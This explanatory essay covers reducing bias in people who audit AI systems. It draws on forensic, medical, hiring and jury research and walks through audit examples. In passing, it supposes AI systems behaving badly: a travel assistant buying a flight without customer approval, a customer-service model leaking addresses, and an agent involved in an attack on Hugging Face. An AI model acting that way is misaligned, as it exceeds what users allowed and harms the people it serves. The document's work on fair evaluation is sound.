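Merlino, Al Namer and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Human Factors and Forensic Document Examiner Methods and Procedures*, tested how the order of presentation affected the judgments of 85 professional document examiners and 28 laypeople. Participants judged whether a questioned signature was genuine by comparing it with signatures known to be genuine. The table shows how often they were right.

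| Presentation | Professionals | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Known signatures first | 94.8% | 79.8% |
| Questioned signature first | 78.6% | 64.4% |
| Sequential unmasking | 74.8% | 61.0% |
| All at once | 71.9% | 69.6% |
| One at a time | 71.2% | 71.1% |

In an experiment on comparing signatures, professionals did slightly better with sequential unmasking than when they saw everything at once, but laypeople did worse. Both groups did best when they saw the known signatures first, which is the order sequential unmasking is meant to avoid. The signatures varied between formats, though, so some formats may have had easier ones. Participants also received no information about a suspect or a crime, so the procedure had no bias from that source to remove. The experiment gives no reason to expect sequential unmasking to improve accuracy in general, but it doesn't show that the procedure fails to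 reduce bias.

A ban on changing earlier decisions would be a mistake. Professionals who first judged a questioned signature on its own changed 28% of their decisions after seeing one known signature. Their first answers could hardly have been more than guesses, since they had nothing to compare the signature with.

A related procedure for police line-ups, showing witnesses one face at a time, has also had mixed results. Merlino, Al Namer and colleagues (2019) note in *A Comparison of Gaze Behavior in Sequential Versus Simultaneous Presentation of Signatures* that it seemed less biased in much of the laboratory research. Later field research suggested that showing all the faces together may lead to fewer false identifications.

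### Blind assessment in medicine

Medical trials provide better evidence on blinding, because in some of them two people assessed the same patients and only one assessor knew who had received the new treatment. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. On average, the assessors who knew made the treatment look better, with odds ratios 36% lower than those of the blinded assessors, though the plausible range was wide, from 4% to 57%.

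A few misjudgements can produce an effect of this size. Suppose a blinded reviewer finds faults in 20 of 100 answers from a new AI model and 30 of 100 from an old one. The odds of a fault are 20 to 80 for the new model and 30 to 70 for the old one, which gives an odds ratio of 0.58. If a second reviewer knows which model is new, likes it, and excuses six of its faults, the odds ratio falls to 0.38. That is 35% lower, although the two reviewers disagree about only 3% of the 200 answers. In the medical trials, reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the difference. An audit team can therefore agree on nearly every answer and still produce a biased comparison.

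A larger review, *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023), found a smaller effect. It pooled comparisons within 83 trials and found that assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its benefit by about 14%. One study that compared different trials and adjusted for other design flaws found no clear effect, but Pitre and colleagues consider its evidence very uncertain. The comparisons within trials deserve more weight because the blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same patients.

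These assessors probably hoped a treatment would work. Reviewers who fear an AI system after reading bad news about it might err in the opposite direction, but we can't estimate by how much from the medical results.

### Structured scoring and fixed criteria

Employers can check their judgements of applicants against later job performance. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a set scale, while an unstructured interview is closer to a conversation. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) discusses revised estimates of how well such methods work, after earlier reviews had overcorrected their figures. Master-HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates* lists the revised correlations with job performance as 0.42 for structured and 0.19 for unstructured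 interviews.

Squaring these correlations suggests that structured interviews account for about 18% of the variation in performance and unstructured ones for about 4%. Results for structured interviews varied a lot (a standard deviation of 0.19), so some did little better than a typical unstructured one. Structured interviews also differ from unstructured ones in both questions and scoring, so these figures don't show how much a scoring guide would help by itself.

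An AI evaluator can go further and fix the pass mark before testing. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 requests for personal data and leaks data in 4 of the other 80. Its leak rate is 4% if refusals count toward the total and 5% if they don't. If the limit is 4.5%, a team that chooses the rule after seeing the results can choose whether the model passes, and a week of hostile headlines might decide which rule it picks. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) asks researchers to decide in advance how to treat refusals, and to disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried first.

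*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that evaluators also register which harms they will look for, how rare a failure they want to be able to detect, and what result would change the decision. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a check on whether an evaluation's design was publicly registered before the evaluation was built. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI publication venues still do not require such registration, and researchers in other fields recommend it overall but say that it can add stress and lengthen projects.

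Registering evaluation criteria proves when a team chose them, but a team that sets its pass mark the morning after a scandal can still be overreacting to the news.

### AI evaluations that use these methods

Several recent evaluations have hidden the source of the work. For *GDPval* (2025), experts ranked unlabelled work from their own occupations, produced by people and AI models, and spent more than an hour on the average comparison. For *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), researchers removed model names and other cues from AI-written analyses for a lung cancer task, then had two experts score each one independently. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the researcher marked university exams with the students' names hidden, and only then looked at the AI's marks. The researcher was the only human marker, so another examiner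 might have set a different standard.

These projects show that blinding is practical, but not how much bias it removed. To measure that, researchers would need a second group of evaluators to score the same work with the names visible.

*EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed protocol for companies, combines blinding with a test of the scoring guide. At least two experts score each piece of work without knowing its source, and a third resolves disagreements. The protocol measures agreement with Cohen's kappa:

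*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If *κ* is below 0.6, the company has to revise the scoring guide before using the scores in a decision. This standard is demanding. The experts in *GDPval* agreed with one another 71% of the time, which gives a *κ* of only 0.42 if they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance. Some of that disagreement may reflect real differences over what good work looks like. If so, a guide that forced agreement could measure something narrower than the quality of the work.

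*Located but Not Releasable* (2026) gives an example of fixed pass marks. Before measuring anything, the researchers archived their thresholds with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and committed never to lower them. The first three tests failed, and each time the researchers redesigned the next stage instead of changing the threshold.

### A worked review

Suppose a company wants to release a customer-service model whose predecessor was in the news for revealing customers' addresses. Three people review the new model.

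The first reviewer reads the news stories and the company's records, and learns that the old model gave out addresses to callers who claimed to be relatives. The reviewer sets up a copy of the system with invented customers and writes 300 requests from supposed relatives, delivery drivers and others. If the model leaks in 1% of such requests, there is about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that all 300 answers are clean, so the test would catch the fault about 95% of the time. Catching a leak rate of 0.1% as reliably would take about 3,000 requests. Before running the test, the reviewer records that a single confirmed disclosure means failure.

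A program sends the requests to the new model, its predecessor and a rival. It then removes the models' names from the 900 answers and gives each answer a random code. Including the predecessor checks the test, because if the old model passes, the test has probably missed the original fault. The second reviewer has not been told which models are being tested. Using only the scoring guide and the list of invented customers, the reviewer marks each answer as a disclosure or not and records how confident they are.

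Suppose the reviewer finds two disclosures by the new model, one certain (a full address) and one doubtful (a street name). The third reviewer now learns the model's name, its history and how the company plans to use it. It turns out that the company has a shop on that street, and the model was telling a caller where to collect a parcel. The third reviewer changes that score and logs the old score, the new one and the reason. The company also plans to add a filter that removes addresses. This doesn't justify erasing the certain disclosure, but it does justify testing the model again with the filter, using new requests, blind scoring and the same pass mark.

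Nobody appears to have tested this procedure as a whole, and the evidence for its steps is uneven:

| Step | What researchers have tested | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| One person turns the incident into a test | Nothing directly comparable | This passes on the risk without passing on the alarm |
| Scorers do not know the model's name | Blinded and unblinded assessors in medical trials | Blinding also works against bad publicity about AI |
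| The team fixes the pass mark first | AI researchers have done it, without a comparison group | Headlines then have less influence on the decision |
| Scorers work independently | Forensic examiners who knew a colleague's verdict | AI auditors defer to colleagues in the same way |
| Context comes later, with a log of changes | Signature comparisons, with no clear gain in accuracy | The delay reduces the influence of news |

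### Where these procedures fall short

Even with a model's name removed, a scorer who uses it every day may recognise its usual phrases or the way it lays out a list. Medical researchers have the same problem. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which something revealed who had received the new treatment, such as a ceramic material visible on X-rays. An audit team can ask scorers to guess the model after they finish. With three models, scorers who can't tell them apart should be right about a third of the time, and a much higher rate would mean the blinding had partly failed. Rewriting every answer in a uniform style would hide more, but it could also remove faults the scorers were supposed to find.

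Some evaluators need to know about the incident. A tester trying to break into a model will work better after reading how somebody broke into the last one. Crime-scene investigators also have to decide where to look, and *Decision-making at the crime scene* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear how to release information to them in stages. For open-ended testing, it may be more practical to assign some testers who have read about the incident and some who have not. The second group is more likely to look for unreported faults.

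Criteria set early can also miss new kinds of failure. The model in the example might keep every address secret but let a stranger change one, so that a customer's parcels go to the wrong house. The scorer should report this even though the guide has no category for it. The team can then write a new criterion and test it on fresh requests, instead of adding it to the old test as if it had been there from the start.

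Finally, a regulator usually knows whose system it is reviewing. NHTSA could hardly investigate Waymo's taxis without knowing which company runs them. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* points out that knowing the treatment is unlikely to bias an objective outcome such as death, and the same should apply to a count of collisions. For matters of judgement, such as whether a car passed a school bus dangerously, the regulator could obscure the company's markings in video clips, mix these clips with clips of other vehicles, and have staff outside the investigation rate them all. Hiding the company's identity would be difficult if no other company used cars of that shape, or if the clip had already been on the news.

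## Correcting judgement after exposure

An evaluator who has already seen the story cannot be blinded to it, so the remaining option is to correct the judgement. Courts have long had this problem, because jurors may have read about a notorious case before the trial. Most remedies courts rely on have done badly in experiments. Psychologists have had more success asking people to write down why their first impression might be wrong.

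### Remedies in court

*Pretrial publicity, judicial remedies, and jury bias* (Kramer, Kerr and Carroll, 1990) tested three remedies for juror bias on 617 adults from jury rolls and 14 students. It compared factual publicity, which contained incriminating information about the defendant, with emotional publicity, which was likely to arouse negative feelings. Instructions from the judge did not reduce the effect of either kind, and deliberation strengthened the bias. A delay of several days between the publicity and the trial was an effective remedy for factual publicity but not for emotional publicity.

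People may forget facts faster than feelings. Bakhshay, Daftary-Kapur and colleagues (2021) note in *Brief of Amici Curiae* that the negative emotions in Kramer's experiment stayed fairly constant over 12 days. Psychologists submitted the brief to the US Supreme Court in support of the Boston Marathon bomber's appeal for closer questioning of jurors. Other evidence on the effect of delay is thin and inconsistent. The Jury Expert (2014) cites a study in which publicity seen a week before the trial had as much effect as publicity seen immediately before it. An auditor who postpones a review for a week might therefore forget a figure from an article but still feel the alarm that a crash video caused. Newspapers may also publish more stories in the meantime.

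Instructions probably fail because jurors can't tell how much the publicity has influenced them. In one experiment that Bakhshay and colleagues describe, about 150 mock jurors read negative or neutral publicity, and the researchers excused everyone who said they could not be impartial. Among the remaining jurors, 53% of those who had read negative publicity voted to convict, compared with 23% of those who had read neutral publicity. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of an experiment on medical decisions, even participants who agreed that they should ignore a decision's outcome rated the decision worse when the outcome was bad.

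Asking an auditor "Can you be fair to this company?" is therefore a poor check. Bakhshay and colleagues want courts to ask jurors what they have read and let the judge decide whether it matters, and a lead auditor could do the same.

Teaching jurors about bias has not worked so far. *Trial by Tabloid* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a video that a federal court in Washington State made to reduce jurors' implicit biases also reduced the effect of publicity. In the study, 330 students read either articles about a murder case or unrelated articles. About nine days later, they watched the trial, some of them after seeing the video. Those who had read about the case were more likely to convict, and the video did not reduce the difference. Jones and colleagues suggest that jurors need a more tailored intervention. A general lesson about implicit bias gives jurors little guidance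 on how to deal with a particular newspaper article.

Another approach is to help jurors remember where they learned something. In *Can jury instructions reduce the negative impact of pretrial publicity?*, Oxford (2024) had 100 people read negative articles about a defendant and watch the trial a week later. Those who took notes or asked questions during the trial remembered it better and could better tell which facts came from the trial and which from the articles, but they were no less likely to convict.

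This suggests that confusion about sources is only part of the problem. A juror may know that a damaging claim came from a newspaper and still think worse of the defendant. But with about 33 people in each group, the Oxford study could easily have missed a 20-point difference in conviction rates. Notes are still worth keeping in an audit, since a colleague can use them to check whether a claim in the report came from a test or the news.

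### Talking it over

Courts also expect jurors to correct one another, but a group decision can amplify a bias that its members share. Suppose five auditors decide by majority whether a system fails, and bad publicity raises each auditor's chance of voting "fail" from 40% to 60%. If they vote independently, the chance that the team fails the system rises from 32% to 68%, nearly twice the increase for each auditor. Discussion can add to this effect if people mostly mention evidence for the side they already favour.

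In a 2017 experiment, Christine Ruva and Christina Guenther tested whether a team does better when only some of its members have seen the publicity. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Keep Your Bias to Yourself* summarises the experiment, which put 648 students on 126 mock juries. The students read articles that were hostile to the defendant, hostile to the victim or irrelevant. A week later, they watched the trial of a woman accused of murdering her husband, then deliberated in groups of four to six.

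In juries where half the members had read articles against the defendant and half had read irrelevant ones, the bias spread during deliberation. Afterwards, the jurors who had read irrelevant articles rated the defendant's guilt much as those who had read the hostile ones did. The experiment could not show whether these jurors had changed their minds or given in to the group.

Mixing jurors with different exposure did help those who had read articles against the victim. Before deliberating, 74% of these jurors voted "not guilty". Afterwards, 84% did if they had deliberated only with people who had read the same articles, and 64% did if they had deliberated on mixed juries. But deliberation did not change how jurors interpreted the evidence, perhaps because they had already interpreted it while watching the trial.

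A second experiment had more mixed results. Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder* reports that Ruva and Anthony Coy showed 495 students the trial of a woman accused of killing a baby in her care. This time, jurors who had read articles against the defendant became more lenient after deliberating, and their verdicts no longer differed significantly from those of jurors who had read nothing about the case. Ruva and Coy think discussion reminded jurors to give the defendant the benefit of reasonable doubt. Bias still spread, but from jurors who had read articles against the prosecution's side that blamed the baby's parents.

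Both experiments used students. In the second, the trial lasted 21 minutes and the deliberation 25, and real juries have much more time to correct mistakes. It is also unclear whether an audit team would become more lenient, because safety auditors often have no rule that favours the system when the evidence is doubtful.

Recordings of deliberations help explain how bias spreads. *What Drives a Jury's Deliberation?* (Ruva, Diaz Ortega and O'Grady, 2022) analysed 63 mock juries and found that the publicity jurors had read slanted their discussion of the trial evidence. Bakhshay and colleagues found that when a juror mentioned a fact from the publicity that had not come out at the trial, the others corrected it less than half the time. An audit team has an advantage over a jury because it can require anyone who makes a claim about the system to cite the test or document that supports it.

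### Considering the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested a more specific instruction, which was to consider the opposite possibility. People tend to accept evidence that suits their existing view and find fault with the rest. The paper reports two experiments, one on how people assess new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of somebody's personality. The instruction reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. A likely reason is that people who already think they are being fair don't know what to do differently, whereas asking themselves what they would think if a study had found the reverse gives them a task.

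Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested the method on 60 car mechanics and dealers at their workplaces. An experimenter arrived in a ten-year-old Opel with a dent and asked whether the car was worth repairing. He told some experts he thought it should sell for 2,800 German marks and others 5,000, then asked whether that was too high or too low and what the car was really worth. Before they gave a figure, he told half of them that a friend considered his price too high (or too low) and asked for arguments against that price.

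Experts who were not asked this question valued the car at 3,563 marks on average if they had heard the high price and 2,520 if they had heard the low one. Among experts who were asked it, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783. The gap between the averages fell from 47% to 16% of the 2,200-mark difference between the anchors. Each group had only 15 experts, so the true reduction could be much smaller.

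Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020), in *Designing to Debias*, ran a far larger online test with 1,221 British public managers and employees. Participants saw a high or a low number, then set a maximum number of days for answering a citizen's email and rated an employee's performance out of 100. Before answering, some had to give two reasons why the number was wrong. The table compares the results with those for the car.

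| Judgement | Gap between high-anchor and low-anchor groups | Gap when people gave reasons against the anchor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the car (marks) | 1,043 | 347 | 67% |
| Days to answer an email | 20.04 | 13.80 | 31% |
| Employee's rating | 18.55 | 9.83 | 47% |

The effects on the four online groups ranged from *d* = 0.23 to *d* = 0.76. Of these tasks, the performance ratings are closest to an audit, since an auditor may also know a system's score from last year. But the cases were short and fictional, and Nagtegaal and colleagues say the method still needs testing in real work. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports a less consistent result. Among people who had seen a high anchor, considering the opposite lowered some of their ratings of a supplier by a *d* of about 0.3 and left others unchanged.

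Nagtegaal and colleagues asked for only two reasons because asking for many can backfire. They cite research on hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one knew the outcome all along. In that research, listing two reasons helped but listing ten did not. Someone who struggles to think of more reasons may conclude that their first impression was right.

Researchers agree more about whether the method works than about why. Mussweiler and colleagues favour the selective-recall explanation of anchoring and think that listing counterarguments balances what people recall. In their experiment, experts who thought of more arguments against the high price tended to give lower valuations, but the correlation was not statistically significant by the usual standard. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered project with 1,968 participants, confirmed that debiasing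 reduces anchoring. But insufficient adjustment or random noise in people's estimates fitted its overall results better than selective recall did.

*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two other explanations. People who think of an opposing possibility may split the difference between the two, or they may become less certain and choose an answer near the middle. A method that only moves people towards the middle will weaken an evaluator's correct strong impressions as well as mistaken ones.

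### Training people in advance

If listing reasons helps with one judgement, training might make it a habit. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, gave people a single session with either a computer game or an instructional video about common biases. The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the failure to see one's own biases, and the habit of explaining behaviour by character instead of circumstances. The second covered anchoring, the assumption that other people think as we do, and representativeness, which means judging by resemblance, as in Tversky and Kahneman's test with engineers and lawyers. City, University of London's *Video games improve decision making* gives these average reductions in bias:

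| Training | Immediately afterwards | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% |
| Video, second experiment | 25% | 19% |

Bownds (2016), in *A way to change adult behaviors*, reports that the follow-up was at two months. The game probably did better because it let players practise and gave them feedback on their own mistakes, which a video cannot do.

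These tests measured bias soon after training or in a follow-up that resembled the first test. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether training had an effect when nobody reminded people of it. Business students played a training game about confirmation bias either before or after working on a course case in which they had to decide whether to enter a race. Racing was the reckless choice, but it was easy to justify by looking only for evidence in its favour. The Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* reports that students who had already trained were 29% less likely to choose it. The effect was as strong for those who had trained at least 43 days earlier as for those who had trained 11 days earlier.

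This extends the original result to a more realistic decision, but Morewedge took part in both studies, so it isn't an independent replication. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* notes that trained students chose the best solution more often, which counts against the worry that training makes people overcorrect. But doubting the obvious answer led to the best solution in this case, so a fairer test of overcorrection would add a case in which the obvious answer is right.

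Across the wider literature, teaching people to avoid cognitive biases has a modest average effect. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, combined results from 41 randomised trials with students and found an improvement of 0.26 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen trained student would do better than a randomly chosen untrained one about 57% of the time. Every study in the review had an unclear or high risk of methodological bias, and representativeness seemed especially hard to reduce. Swaryandini and colleagues also doubt how well the lessons carry over outside the classroom.

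Professionals may respond to training differently from students. In *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025), a workshop for people who design software systems reduced anchoring and excessive optimism, and practitioners improved more than students. But Nagtegaal and colleagues cite an educational programme for public servants that did not overcome anchoring. None of these researchers trained people to deal with news coverage, so a company that buys such a course for its auditors should still ask them to write down counterarguments in each review.

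### When the story turns out to be wrong

A news story can still affect an evaluator's judgement after they learn that it was false. Suppose a newspaper publishes a screenshot of a chatbot telling a user to mix two dangerous cleaning products, and an auditor concludes that the developer must have rushed its safety tests. The newspaper then admits that the screenshot was fake. The auditor accepts this but may still believe that the developer is careless, without noticing that the screenshot was their only reason to think so.

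Bakhshay and colleagues call this belief persistence, and their account of how jurors reason helps to explain it. Jurors turn what they know into a story, fill the gaps with information from outside the trial, and then interpret later evidence to fit the story. If someone later removes one fact, the rest of the story still seems plausible, including conclusions that depended on that fact.

A correction should therefore work better if it gives another explanation for what people saw. "The screenshot was fake" leaves the scandal only partly explained to the auditor, while "A user edited the screenshot, and the log shows that the chatbot refused the request" gives a complete alternative. Ruva and Coy's second experiment offers some indirect support. They suggest that the articles blaming the baby's parents may have been so influential because they gave jurors another explanation of the death,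 but they did not set out to compare corrections with and without an alternative.

*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* tested corrections more directly. Participants read about a research study and then learned that it was invented. In the counter-explanation condition, the researchers repeated that the study was invented, pointed out that the opposite might be true, and asked participants to write at least three arguments for the opposite. In the counter-speech condition, the researchers supplied three such arguments and asked participants to think about them and look for more. The paper recommends counter-speech, along with training that makes people aware of the bias. Supplying the arguments is also practical because people don't have to struggle to invent them.

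In Longoni and colleagues' third study, a note telling readers that different states use different algorithms similarly gave them a reason not to generalise. An organisation correcting a mistake about an AI system could do the same. When the Forecasting Research Institute withdrew its claim that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress, it explained what the 23% measured, which gave readers something to remember in place of the error.

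### Writing down reasons before scoring

Considering the opposite is the best-supported of these methods for someone who has already read a story, and an AI evaluator can combine it with a base rate. Suppose an auditor has read that one company's travel assistant bought a flight without the customer's approval. The auditor must now rate the same risk in another company's assistant, and at first guesses a 50% chance that it has the fault.

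1. The auditor writes down the two strongest reasons why the failure would not recur in this system. Here, the second assistant uses a different model, and customers have to enter a code before it can pay for anything.
2. The auditor checks both reasons against the company's records and the software itself. A reason that fails the check no longer counts.
3. The auditor looks up the base rate. Suppose the audit firm has tested 40 comparable assistants for unapproved purchases and found the fault in 4 of them, or 10%.
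4. Only then does the auditor estimate the risk and give a score on the written scale.

If both reasons hold up, the auditor might assign a 5% chance that the second assistant has the same fault because of something it shares with the first. The formula for transference then gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or about 15%, far below the first guess.

Now suppose the check shows that customers with a saved card can skip the code, and that both companies bought the same payment software. The auditor might raise the estimated chance of an inherited fault to 70%, and the formula then gives 73%. The story deserves more weight than the auditor first gave it.

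The base rate comes after the reasons because it may not change someone's mind on its own, and it did not close the gap in Longoni and colleagues' second study. The score comes last because a written number can also become an anchor. Nobody has tested the full sequence on AI evaluators, and the experiments on its first step mostly involved prices and ratings.

### Overcorrection

An evaluator determined not to be swayed by the news may give too little weight to a relevant incident. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) showed that people can overcorrect in this way. Participants first did an apparently unrelated task that brought certain character traits to mind, then made a judgement for which those traits were relevant. Their judgements normally shifted towards the traits, but shifted away from them when the researchers reminded participants of the earlier task.

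Mussweiler and colleagues point out that people can subtract a bias only if they know its direction and size, and people rarely know the size. They argue that considering the opposite avoids this difficulty, but in both their car experiment and Nagtegaal's study, the researchers told people which way to argue. An auditor at work has no such guidance and may argue against an impression that was already accurate. Mussweiler and colleagues warn in a footnote that the method can then make the judgement worse.

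Their second experiment shows how this could happen. They gave 31 students a number, either 20% or 80%, and described it as random. They then asked for the chance that a German politician would win an election or a nomination. Whichever number they had seen, students who had to list three arguments against that outcome gave lower estimates than those who had to list three in favour. Someone who had seen 20% and then argued against the outcome would therefore tend to give an estimate even further from the middle.

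An auditor who lists only reasons for reassurance will probably become more reassured, whether or not the reasons are true. For example, an auditor reviewing OpenAI's next agent might try to be fair to the company by noting that the attack on Hugging Face involved earlier models. That is a good reason only if OpenAI has changed whatever caused the attack. If the new agent learned from the same scoring program, the attack is strong evidence about the new agent, and discounting that evidence would be a worse mistake than reading too much into a headline. A colleague who has not seen the list can write the two strongest reasons why the failure would recur, and the auditor can then check them in the same way.

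An audit firm can also check its own records for overcorrection. If its auditors gave each of 40 publicised faults a 15% chance of recurring, about 6 should recur in later testing. If 15 did, that would suggest the auditors were discounting bad news too heavily.
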